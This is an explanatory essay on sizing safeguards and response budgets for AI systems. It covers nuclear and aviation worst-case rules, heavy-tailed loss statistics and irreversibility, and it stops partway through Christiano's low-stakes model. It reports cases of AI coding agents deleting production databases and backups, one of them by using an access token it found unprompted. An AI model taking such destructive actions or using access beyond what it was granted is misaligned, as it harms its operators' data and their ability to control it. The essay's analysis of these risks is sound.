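# Sizing AI safeguards and response budgets to the worst plausible single failure

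## What does it mean to size safeguards to the worst plausible single failure?

An organisation that builds or runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems has to decide how much to spend preparing for failures. It can base the amount on the failures it sees in an ordinary year, or on the most damaging outcome that a single failure could plausibly have, even if nothing like that has ever happened to it. Nuclear engineers and aircraft designers have planned around worst cases for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

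A *safeguard* is a measure put in place before a failure to make it less likely or less harmful. For an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own), a safeguard might be a cap on the payments it can make, or a requirement that a person approve every deletion. A *response budget* is the money, staff, equipment and authority that the organisation holds ready to stop a failure, repair the damage and compensate the people harmed. It includes cash, backups of the data, and on-call engineers authorised to switch the agent off without asking anyone.

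*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a model from the engineering of critical systems, such as flight controls, that covers both safeguards and response budgets. A system that starts out working properly may develop an error, which may lead either to a safe stop or to a real loss, after which people try to recover. Safeguards make errors rarer or make a safe stop more likely when one occurs. The response budget pays for halting the loss and for the recovery. The right balance between the two differs from system to system.

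How often a failure happens and how much harm it does are separate quantities. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with an invented industrial plant. In its example, there is a 1-in-10 chance each year that steam from a valve scalds a worker, and a 1-in-10,000 chance that a toxic gas leak poisons an operator. For financial risks, assessors often multiply the cost of an event by its probability to get an *expected loss*. They usually sort injuries and deaths into severity bands instead of putting a price on them.

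Very different risks can have the same expected loss. A thousand mistakes a year at $1,000 each have an expected loss of $1 million a year, and so does a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $1 billion mistake. An organisation can pay for the small mistakes out of ordinary income. If the large one happens, the organisation has to find $1 billion that year, or others bear the loss.

### Worst, plausible and single

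The *worst plausible single failure* is the most damaging outcome that one event could set off, excluding outcomes that informed people would dismiss as too unlikely to plan for.

Identifying the worst failure requires a way to measure severity. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that complex systems often fail because someone drew the system's boundary too narrowly. An AI company can underestimate its worst case in the same way, by counting only its own repair bills and leaving out what customers and bystanders lose. Some harms are also hard to rank. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how to compare distress spread thinly across a chatbot's many users with pollution and injuries from a chemical plant controlled by AI. They regard whether such risks are tolerable as a social and political question that engineers cannot settle alone.

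By any measure, the worst imaginable event has no upper limit, because a planner can always add another coincidence or another thousand victims. Planners therefore consider only plausible events. A MIRI essay describes this as looking for the credible scenario with the worst consequences. At an oil refinery, an exploding reactor is credible but a meteor strike is not. Nuclear engineers set a separate limit for each kind of danger, such as the largest credible tsunami or the largest object that could crash into the reactor building. If the building can survive that object, they don't have to study smaller ones.

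A failure can be plausible without being likely, and experts can disagree about which failures are plausible. The MIRI essay treats human extinction as the worst credible outcome of advanced AI. Bloomfield and Rushby want companies and governments to make commitments on representative risks as well as worst cases, because minor harms may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. They also doubt that planners can easily list the dangers of AI the way nuclear engineers list floods, earthquakes and impacts.

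"Single" limits the plan to one initiating event and everything that follows from it. The event can be a technical fault, a human mistake or an attack, and it can affect more than one part. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) counts any set of failures that nobody can show to be independent of each other as a single failure. The aircraft maker Bombardier asked for a narrower definition, based on one occurrence that affects one component. According to the agency's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), it refused because it wanted manufacturers to treat several parts failing together as they would one failure.

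A *common-cause failure* is one fault that makes several systems or safeguards fail together. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give a flood and a loss of cooling as examples. They also describe *common-mode failure*, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they run the same software.

Suppose two safeguards each fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million times. But if one in ten of each safeguard's failures has a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 10,000 times. That is a hundred times as often, even though neither safeguard has become less reliable on its own.

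A single cause can affect many AI systems at once, because thousands of customers may use copies of one model and a developer may send the same update to all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby point to the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, when one faulty update to a security product disabled computers around the world. McDermid and colleagues ask whether engineers could use the idea of common-mode failure to judge the strength of AI guardrails, the controls meant to keep a model from producing harmful output. Using several guardrails in a row gives much less protection than it appears to if one trick gets past all of them.

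Some harms do not come from a single failure. Two unrelated faults may coincide, and other harms, such as a slow loss of trust in institutions, have no identifiable initiating event.

### The accident a nuclear plant must withstand

Nuclear regulators call the accident they plan for a *design-basis accident*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary defines it as a postulated accident that a plant must withstand without losing anything necessary for public health and safety. "Postulated" means that the designer has to assume the accident happens and show that the plant can withstand it.

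Most member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have adopted its safety standards. According to its guide for designers of new nuclear plants, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, a design-basis accident should have at most minor radiological consequences, on or off the site, and nobody living nearby should have to shelter or leave.

Accidents beyond the design basis remain as *residual risk*, the risk left after an organisation has provided for the failures it chose to plan for. The MIRI essay contrasts this with inherent risk, the risk if nobody does anything. The difference between the two is how much the spending has reduced the risk, or is thought to have reduced it. An older entry in the American nuclear regulator's glossary, *Beyond design-basis accidents*, describes accidents that are possible but that designers did not fully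 consider because they thought them too unlikely. Engineers still analyse such accidents to learn how much a plant can withstand.

In 2011, the earthquake and tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan were more powerful than the plant's designers had allowed for. The plant withstood the earthquake, but the tsunami came over the seawall. The IAEA (2016) took findings from the disaster into account when it revised its standard for plant design.

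Under that standard, designers must also consider "design extension conditions", which are accidents more severe than the design-basis ones or accidents with additional failures. The target for these accidents is looser. Neighbours may have to take protective action, as long as it is limited in time and area and they have enough time to take it. The IAEA asks for "practical elimination" of the gravest releases, meaning that the design should leave no realistic possibility of a release that happens too quickly for emergency measures or is too large for limited measures to handle.

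The IAEA groups nuclear safety measures into five levels of defence. The first four are mostly safeguards: sound construction, systems that catch abnormal operation, equipment for controlling accidents, and equipment for limiting the effects of a melting core. The fifth is emergency response on and off the site, the nuclear industry's nearest equivalent of a response budget.

### Aviation's single-failure rule

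Aircraft designers start from a level of harm rather than a particular accident. Under the FAA's rule for aircraft systems, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. "Catastrophic" here means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

These are separate demands, and a very reliable part does not satisfy both. The designer must assume that any one part may fail on any flight, however unlikely the failure, and show that the result is not catastrophic. FAA guidance allows narrow exceptions, for instance when a failure is so physically implausible that the agency can agree it will never occur. Designers meet the demand with backup systems, separation between systems so that one failure does not cause another, warnings to the crew, and structures that limit the damage.

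Milder failures may happen more often. The FAA's guidance sets out the scale:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
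| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion, and not from a single failure |

If a particular failure has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight hour, and all the aeroplanes of one type fly 100 million hours in total, there is roughly a 1-in-10 chance that any of them will ever suffer it. The FAA began to use such numbers in 1982, as aircraft systems grew more complex. It still does not generally accept a calculation alone as proof that a failure is extremely improbable, because the analysis is too uncertain.

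Most of the residual risk comes from combinations of independent failures, which the FAA limits by probability rather than forbids. It has stricter rules for hidden failures, because a backup that has failed unnoticed gives no protection. Where a hidden failure and one more failure would together be catastrophic, the manufacturer must first show that further protection is impractical. The combined probability of the hidden failures must be no more than 1 in 1,000. With one of them already present, the remaining chance of catastrophe must still be remote, on the order of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less.

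The rule excludes some single failures. An engine rotor that bursts out of its casing can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once, but the FAA deals with that danger under other regulations. The agency also exempts some evacuation equipment, because evacuations vary too much to determine the probabilities. Even where the rule applies, it can fall short if engineers miss a failure or misjudge its effects. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor. Nobody had properly dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in that one sensor.

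The nuclear regulators and the FAA specify an outcome rather than a sum of money, and the designer spends what it takes to reach it. An organisation that sets its own budget needs a rule for deciding how much to spend.

### Four ways to set the amount

A hypothetical company's AI agents make 100 small mistakes a year, each costing $10,000. Every year there is also a 1-in-50 chance of a $20 million failure, such as a leak of customer records, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $600 million failure, in which one bad update corrupts every client's accounts.

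The company can budget for the *typical incident*, a failure of the size and kind it sees in an ordinary year. It then hires enough people and sets aside enough money to handle small mistakes that cost $1 million a year in total.

The company can budget for the *average loss*, weighting the cost of each failure by its probability. The small mistakes contribute $1 million, the leak $400,000 and the corrupted accounts $600,000, for a total of $2 million a year. Half of that comes from failures the company will probably not see this year or next, so its losses are *heavy-tailed*, meaning rare extremes make up much of the long-run total.

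It can pick a percentile, such as 99.5%, and hold enough to cover the losses of all but the worst year in 200. Financial firms call this amount the value at risk. Here it is $21 million, the cost of a year with the usual small mistakes and one leak. Losses would exceed that in only about one year in 1,000.

Or it can budget for the *worst plausible single failure*, which costs $600 million. Probability then matters only when the company and its advisers decide whether a 1-in-1,000 event is too unlikely to plan for. If they exclude it, the figure falls to $20 million. If they include it, the company may need less than $600 million in cash, because safeguards can make the failure smaller. Suppose the company sends each update to one-twentieth of its clients at a time and checks the results before continuing. If the checks work, a bad update costs about $30 million, and the response budget has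 to cover that.

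## When does one rare loss outweigh all the ordinary ones?

A larger hypothetical firm runs AI agents and has $400 million of capital to absorb losses. It makes 200 small errors every year. It may also have a serious failure, a rare failure or both, and the two occur independently.

| Failure | Cost | How often | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors | $20,000 each | 200 every year | $4 million |
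| Serious failure | $30 million | 20% chance each year | $6 million |
| Rare failure | $1 billion | 1% chance each year | $10 million |

In about four years out of five, only the small errors occur and the firm loses $4 million. Its losses average $20 million a year, and half of that comes from a failure that happens about once a century. A firm that budgets for its usual year sets aside a fifth of its average loss.

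At 1% a year, the rare failure adds as much to the average loss as everything else combined, and at 2% it would add twice as much. At 0.1% it would add only $1 million, less than the small errors do, but it would still be the only failure that could ruin the firm by itself. To lose $400 million through small errors, the firm would have to make 20,000 of them in a year, a hundred times the usual number.

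### Value at risk and expected shortfall

The firm can have four kinds of year:

| What happens | Probability | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small errors only | 79.2% | $4 million |
| Small errors and the serious failure | 19.8% | $34 million |
| Small errors and the rare failure | 0.8% | $1,004 million |
| All three | 0.2% | $1,034 million |

The first two kinds of year make up 99% of years, so $34 million covers the firm's losses in all but the worst 1%. This amount is its value at risk at 99%, and by that standard its $400 million of capital is nearly twelve times what it needs. At 99.5%, the value at risk rises to $1,004 million, which leaves the firm $604 million short.

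Value at risk doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. If the rare failure cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the value at risk at 99% would still be $34 million. *Expected shortfall* includes those losses because it is the average loss in the worst years. Of the firm's worst 1% of years, four in five cost $1,004 million and one in five costs $1,034 million, so the expected shortfall is $1,010 million. With a $10 billion failure, it would be about ten times as much.

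Expected shortfall is also less sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. If the firm raises its estimate for the rare failure from 0.9% to 1.1% a year, value at risk at 99% jumps from $34 million to $1,004 million, while expected shortfall rises from $912 million to $1,011 million. No firm has a long enough history to tell those two probabilities apart.

### The Pareto distribution

Real losses come in more than three sizes. The most popular model for heavy-tailed losses is the *Pareto distribution*, which Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, define in this way:

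P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α, for x ≥ θ

The left side is the probability that a loss X exceeds x. The smallest loss the model covers is θ, and α is the *tail index*. A loss ten times as large is 10^α times as rare, so a lower index means a heavier tail. If the smallest loss is $1 million and the index is 1.5, about 1 loss in 32 exceeds $10 million and 1 in 1,000 exceeds $100 million.

If the index α is above 1, the average loss is θ × α/(α − 1). If it is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Splitting the losses into bands of $1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on shows why. Each band adds 10^(1 − α) times as much to the average as the band below it. At an index of 1.5, each band adds about a third as much as the one before, and together they add up to an average of $3 million. At an index of 1, every band adds the same amount and there is no last band, so the total grows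 without limit. At 0.7, each band adds twice as much as the one before.

With an index above 1, the largest 1% of losses account for 0.01^(1 − 1/α) of the long-run total:

| Tail index | How many times rarer a loss ten times as large is | Average loss, if the smallest is $1 million | Share of the total from the largest 1% of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | $1.5 million | 5% |
| 1.5 | 32 | $3 million | 22% |
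| 1.1 | 13 | $11 million | 66% |
| 0.7 | 5 | Infinite | Approaches 100% as losses accumulate |

At an index of 1.1, half of all losses are below $1.9 million, although the average is $11 million. Someone who has seen only a handful of losses will probably think the problem is much smaller than it is.

The index α also determines how far value at risk falls below expected shortfall, the average of the losses that exceed it. For a single Pareto loss, expected shortfall is α/(α − 1) times value at risk, which is 1.5 times at an index of 3 and 11 times at 1.1. *Impact of Insurance for Operational Risk* (2010) points out that when the index is below 1, expected shortfall is infinite while value at risk remains finite. A company with such losses can still report a value at risk that looks normal.

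Chen and Wang accept that losses can't be infinite because the world's money is finite, but they argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better and that the average of real losses may never stabilize as more losses occur. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) describes the practice of cutting the distribution off at some maximum, which makes the mean finite.

A cap makes the average loss finite, but if the tail is heavy enough, the average depends mostly on the cap. For example, if the tail index is 0.7, the smallest loss is $1 million, and any loss above the cap counts as equal to the cap, the average is $24 million with a $1 billion cap and $50 million with a $10 billion cap. With an index of 1.5, the average is just under $3 million in both cases. So when the tail is very heavy, even a planner who only wants the average must first estimate the worst plausible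 loss.

### The single big jump

When losses are heavy-tailed, a terrible year almost always comes from one enormous loss rather than an unusual number of moderate ones. Probability theorists call this the *principle of a single big jump*.

Suppose a firm has two independent Pareto losses, each with an index of 1.5 and a minimum of $1 million, and they total more than $100 million. The chance that at least one loss exceeds $100 million is about 1 in 500. Each loss has a 1-in-354 chance of exceeding $50 million, so the chance that both do is 1 in 125,000. A single loss above $100 million is therefore 250 times as likely as two losses above $50 million. This is because doubling a loss of any size makes it only 2.8 times rarer under this distribution, which is a much smaller reduction in probability than requiring a second loss above $50 million.

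Thin tails reverse the result. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x million dollars is e^(−x²), which shrinks much faster as x grows. The chance that two such losses both exceed $2 million is about 1 in 3,000, while the chance that at least one of them exceeds $4 million is about 1 in 4.4 million. A total above $4 million is therefore far more likely to come from two fairly large losses than from one huge one. *Clustering of large deviations events in heavy-tailed moving average processes* (2025) contrasts the "catastrophe" that produces extreme totals under heavy tails with the "conspiracy" of many mild deviations that produces them under thin tails.

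Lehtomaa (2015), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, sets out the usual conditions. The losses must be independent, never negative and drawn from the same distribution. That distribution must be *subexponential*, meaning that for very large x, the chance that two losses together exceed x is about twice the chance that one loss does:

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2 as x → ∞

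The limit is 2 because either loss can be the one that exceeds x. Pareto distributions of any index have this limit. So does the lognormal, another common model for losses, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. A distribution can therefore have this limit even if its average is finite.

According to *Large Deviations of Factor Models with Regularly-Varying Tails* (2019), the idea still holds, up to a constant factor, when the losses follow different distributions. But this result concerns extreme totals. If a firm overspends its usual budget by 10%, the cause may well be a few extra errors.

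The independence condition is harder to satisfy. When a fault in shared software hits thousands of customers, each loss may be moderate, but together they count as a single failure. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, count insurance claims this way, treating all those that followed the 2023 attack on MOVEit, a file-transfer program, as a single event.

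### Tail indices in real losses

Statisticians usually estimate a tail index from only the largest losses, because everyday losses often follow a different pattern. Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, used a threshold to separate "cyber risks of daily life" from extreme ones. The *Hill estimator*, a standard method, averages how far the losses above the threshold exceed it on a logarithmic scale. The index is 1 divided by that average, so it is lower when the largest losses are more spread out.

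Another method ranks the losses from largest to smallest and plots the logarithm of rank against the logarithm of size. Pareto losses fall on a straight line whose steepness is the index. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning applied both methods to three databases in *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (2023). These are their results from the second method, which they found less biased. SAS and Advisen are commercial databases of losses, and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse is a non-profit that records data breaches.

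| Losses | Database | Largest cases used | Tail index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of malicious cyber incidents | Advisen | 87 of 2,476 | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 |
| Cost of negligent cyber incidents | Advisen | 34 of 357 | 0.64 | 0.33–0.94 |
| Cost of malicious cyber incidents | SAS | 67 of 1,451 | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 |
| Cost of negligent cyber incidents | SAS | 43 of 516 | 1.15 | 0.66–1.64 |
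| Cost of other malicious operational losses | SAS | 127 of 5,736 | 1.05 | 0.79–1.30 |
| Cost of other negligent operational losses | SAS | 353 of 12,551 | 1.11 | 0.95–1.28 |
| Records exposed in malicious breaches | Privacy Rights Clearinghouse | 572 of 2,011 | 0.43 | 0.38–0.48 |

Eling and colleagues conclude that cyber losses have no finite average in most cases. The evidence for this is weaker for financial costs, because five of the six intervals include 1, so the average could be finite or infinite. The tails are heavy either way. Even at 1.64, the highest value in any of the intervals, the largest 1% of losses would make up about 17% of the total. Half of the malicious incidents with known costs in Advisen cost $150,000 or less, but the average was $17.8 million.

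Advisen gives a financial loss for only a small minority of its incidents, and SAS leaves out losses below $100,000. The estimated index can change a lot with the choice of threshold. For accounts exposed through negligence, Eling and colleagues got 0.38 from the 2,055 largest cases and 0.74 from the 27 largest.

Other researchers have found similar tails. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports Hill estimates below 1 for cyber losses from 2008 to 2020, largely regardless of the type of business. Chen and Wang cite Moscadelli's analysis of banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud, mistakes and failed systems. The tail index ranged from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business and was below 1 in six of them, though clearly so in only two. Chen and Wang's survey also gives 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear power accidents and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting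 wildfires in Alberta.

Some tails are lighter. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) found a tail index of about 1.2 for a set of mostly fraud-related cyber complaints, which implies a finite average. *Systemic Risk and Default Cascades in Global Equity Markets* (2026) reports indices from 1.5 to 4.8 for daily losses on 30 traded assets, mostly shares. An investor's trading history is therefore a better guide to future losses than a company's history of cyber incidents.

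Data breaches have a heavier tail when measured in records than in dollars. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, examined 1,713 American breaches of more than 10,000 records each. The largest accounted for 3 billion of the 14 billion records. But the cost per record falls as breaches get bigger, from an average of about $148 in breaches of up to 100,000 records to between $1 and $5 in those above 50 million. Multiplying the number of records in the largest possible breach by the average cost per record will therefore greatly overestimate its cost.

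Henderson and colleagues used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that hit several organisations at once. Their power law index of 0.74 means that an event ten times as large is only about 5.5 times as rare. However, they measured size by the number of victims, which is a rough substitute for economic loss. A lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually thins out faster, fitted the data about as well as the power law. Two distributions can fit the events seen so far equally well and still give very different odds for one a hundred times larger.

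### Why past averages mislead

Even 30 years of perfect records will almost never give the hypothetical firm's true average annual loss. The firm has a 26% chance of suffering its $1 billion failure at least once in that time. In the other 74% of cases, its recorded losses average about $10 million a year, half the true average. If the failure happens once, they average about $43 million a year, more than twice the true average.

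A clean record also rules out very little. If the real chance of the rare failure were 5% a year, the firm would still have a 21% chance of getting through 30 years without one. The average loss over those 30 years would be about $10 million a year, while the true average would be $60 million.

With an index below 1, waiting for more data doesn't help much, because the average keeps rising. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated an index of about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost per breach. They calculated that the running total grows in proportion to time raised to the power of 1/0.7, so over a period ten times as long, the total is about 27 times as large and the yearly average about 2.7 times as high. The average rises even if breaches become neither more frequent nor more severe, because a longer period is more likely to include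 rarer, larger ones.

The largest loss on record is a poor guide too. Eling and colleagues recount that the hacking of the retailer TJX, reported in 2007, exposed nearly 94 million card details and was the largest known data breach at the time. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) tried to estimate the largest breach possible. They analysed 619 large breaches up to April 2015 and found strong statistical evidence of a maximum, at about 200 million records, which they expected to grow by half over the next five years. But in 2017 Yahoo disclosed that a 2013 breach, which happened before the researchers collected their data, had affected all of its roughly 3 billion accounts, 15 times the estimated maximum.

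Extrapolating from smaller events avoids treating the largest past event as an upper limit, but the results are very uncertain. Henderson and colleagues estimate that a roughly $200 billion event, a hundred times the size of MOVEit, should happen about once every 206 years. Across 10,000 random resamplings of their data, the estimates had a standard deviation of 621 years. The method also assumes that the future will resemble the period that produced the data. That is doubtful for AI agents, since Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the worst AI incidents appear to be getting more severe.

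## How does a catastrophic action differ from a large loss that can be recovered?

How hard an organisation should work to prevent a failure depends on whether anyone could repair the damage, as well as on how much money would be lost. A bank that loses $20 million to a fraudster usually opens as normal the next morning, but a small clinic that loses the only copy of its patients' records may have to close, even if the disk that held them cost only a few hundred dollars.

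A *recoverable loss* is a loss of any size that someone can repair or absorb so that those harmed can carry on. A *catastrophic action* is one act, or a short run of acts, that is complete before anyone can correct it and causes harm that nobody can undo or absorb.

### Four tests

The first question about a failure is whether anyone can undo it. A bank can move money back between its own accounts, but nobody can make people forget a secret that an agent has published. Many actions fall in between. *POLAR* (2026), which describes a system for preventing risky actions by AI agents, scores an action's reversibility from 0 to 1. An action with an exact reverse can score 1. If another action only partly makes up for it, the score falls according to how much is lost, so losing a fifth of the value might mean a score of 0.8. An action that is reversible only while a condition holds, such as a booking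 with free cancellation until midnight, scores zero once the condition lapses. Actions that use something up for good or have effects outside the system also score zero. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would be possible but prohibitively costly.

Even if nobody can undo the harm, those harmed may be able to absorb it. A $30 million loss is less than a tenth of the capital of a firm with $400 million, but three times that of a firm with $10 million. The firm that caused the harm may be much better able to absorb the loss than its victims, so the loss is not recoverable just because that firm survives.

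It also matters whether the harm takes longer than people need to notice and stop it. If an agent sends 1,000 wrong invoices over a day, staff may notice after the first 50 and stop it. If it erases a disk with one command, they have no chance to intervene. Even a slow failure can finish before anyone reacts if nobody is watching.

Finally, an action can make a repairable mistake permanent by destroying what people would need to repair it. An agent might delete the backups along with the data, erase the logs that would show what it did, or lock out the staff who could switch it off.

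Four invented cases show how the tests combine:

| Failure | Can anyone undo it? | Can those harmed absorb it? | Is there time to stop it? | Do the means of correction survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database that has a separate backup | Yes, apart from the newest entries | Yes | No | Yes |
| An agent deletes the same database, with no backup | Only as far as other records allow | Not if the business depends on the data | No | No |
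| An agent sends $25 million to a fraudster | Only if a bank freezes the money in time | Depends on the payer's capital | Sometimes | Yes |
| An AI-controlled valve releases gas that kills neighbours | No | No | Often not | Usually |

The two deletions use the same command and take the same few seconds. With a nightly backup, the company loses at most a day's entries and some hours of work. Without one, it has to rebuild its records from emails and bank statements, and it permanently loses anything they don't contain.

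The payment could be a recoverable loss or a catastrophic one. If the bank freezes the money before the fraudster moves it on, the company gets it back. If not, a company with $400 million of capital loses a sixteenth of it and carries on, while a company with $10 million becomes insolvent.

The gas release is catastrophic even if the plant's controls still work and its owner can easily pay damages. Compensation may help the families, but it doesn't bring back the people who died. An action can therefore be catastrophic without destroying any means of correction.

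Most actions AI agents take are far less serious than a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls, which are requests by an agent to run a piece of software. About 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which nobody can unsend but which usually does little harm even if it is wrong. The 0.8% estimate is uncertain because Anthropic's model Claude classified each call in isolation, and a command to delete a file may look the same whether or not a backup exists. Anthropic also warns that reassuring averages can hide the riskiest uses, where one error can have serious consequences.

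### Recovering from two deletions by AI agents

In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, asked an AI coding agent to help set up a new website. The agent used Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure based on a file that lists what already exists. That file was still on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began building duplicates (Grigorev, 2026, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*).

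Grigorev stopped the work, told the agent to remove the duplicates and copied the old file across. The agent loaded that file, which listed the real course platform, and ran a command that destroyed everything the file listed. This deleted two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, along with the automatic backups.

Grigorev upgraded to a support plan with faster responses, which added about 10% to the bill from Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider. While waiting, Grigorev worked out how to keep the current course running without the data and expected the records of older courses to be lost permanently. Amazon's engineers found a backup that customers could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, recovering data that included a table of 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev has since set up backups that Terraform does not control and a nightly job that restores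 a copy and checks that it works.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had a similar failure that April. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of the company's cloud provider, Railway. An AI agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the company's live database. Deletions made on Railway's website took effect only after 48 hours, but the interface the agent used deleted the database immediately, and the backups seemed to vanish too.

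The founder of PocketOS began rebuilding records from payments, calendars and emails, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. But Railway kept disaster backups at another site, and it recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the founder's 27 April message announcing the recovery. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by the route the agent used, which gives people time to stop one.

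Both companies recovered because their cloud provider held copies that they could not see. Neither had arranged this as part of its own response budget, and it would not have worked for every deletion. Soon after the PocketOS case, docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked Railway to restore the bookings, customer details and financial records of a children's science education business. The customer did not say whether a person or an AI agent had run the command that wiped them. The reply was that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole storage volume, but covered a command run inside a working database only if the customer had made backups. The business had to try to reconstruct its data from the database's log of changes.

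### The objection that every loss is irreversible

Even Grigorev's recovered loss was irreversible in one respect, because students could not use the platform that day and cannot get the day back. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein addresses this objection in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), writing that all losses are irreversible because time is linear. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If every choice is irreversible, irreversibility would not distinguish catastrophic actions from ordinary ones.

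Sunstein replies that whether an act is irreversible depends on how narrowly one describes it, and that every act is irreversible if described in enough detail. But people who worry about irreversible environmental damage mean a large change for the worse that is permanent or nearly so. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but it is too small a loss to call for special precautions.

On this view, irreversibility makes a serious harm worse but does not make a trivial one serious. Sunstein compares this to the American rule on preliminary injunctions, which are court orders that stop someone from acting while a case is under way. The person asking for one must show that, without it, harm that is both irreparable and serious is likely. Sunstein also accepts that there may be no sharp line between reversible and irreversible harm, since people can often restore a damaged place and the question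 is how much that costs.

Cost is also the wrong measure for some losses. Sunstein argues that when people call the extinction of a species irreversible, they mean that the species is unique and that they don't value it the way they value money, not just that adequate compensation would be expensive. The species still isn't infinitely valuable, and people have to weigh it against other things. The same reasoning supports risk assessors' habit of sorting deaths into severity bands instead of pricing them.

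Sunstein separately argues for special precautions against catastrophic harm because people tend to underestimate how much a huge but unlikely loss adds to the expected loss, and because sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have a more precise reason to treat irreversible choices differently. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices such as whether to log a virgin redwood forest or preserve it. If the authorities preserve the forest now, they can still log it later, but they can't undo logging. Preserving it therefore has extra value when they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth.

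Suppose logging a forest would bring in $100 million. Preserving it will turn out to be worth either $180 million or $10 million, with equal chances, so $95 million on average. If the authorities must decide now, logging is the better choice. If they wait a year and find out which figure is right, they can preserve the forest in the first case and log it in the second. They then get either $180 million or $100 million, an average of $140 million. That is $40 million more than logging at once, so they should wait if the delay costs less than that.

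Economists call this gain *quasi-option value*. It requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of guidance on cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the uncertainty. It also cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but getting the ordinary values of the forest right mattered considerably more. A planner who has badly misjudged how much harm a failure would do will not fix that error by adding a premium for irreversibility.

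The same reasoning applies when an AI agent deletes data. Suppose 1 deletion in 1,000 is a mistake that would cost a company $5 million if it couldn't be undone, and the company would notice the mistake within 48 hours. Keeping deleted data recoverable for 48 hours is then worth up to $5,000 per deletion on average, far more than the storage usually costs. Keeping it is worth nothing if nobody would notice the mistake in that time.

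Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein's main example is climate change, where greenhouse gases accumulate while governments wait for better evidence, but money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered if the danger turns out to be small. An organisation that makes an AI agent wait for a person to approve a security fix faces a smaller version of this problem, since an attacker may copy its data in the meantime and nobody can make the attacker give up the copy. The planner has to compare the likelihood and size of the irreversible losses from waiting with those from acting.

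### When average performance is enough

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people want), has mathematically described situations in which no single decision can be catastrophic. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, and only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

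The system makes T decisions, one after another. For decision number t, let U[t](y) be the value that people can expect overall if the system chooses y and then behaves as they want at every later step. The symbol ρ (rho) is a limit on how much one decision can matter:

U[t](y) − U[t](y′) ≤ ρ, for any two choices y and y′

Because U assumes good behaviour afterwards, ρ counts only the harm that later good decisions could not repair. If a deleted database has a backup, ρ counts the outage and the restoration work; otherwise it counts the loss of the data.

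The delay k is the number of decisions the system makes before people can correct it. If k is 500, people can train the system on the outcome of one decision in time for the decision 500 steps later. The product ρk is the most harm the system can do before the correction takes effect.

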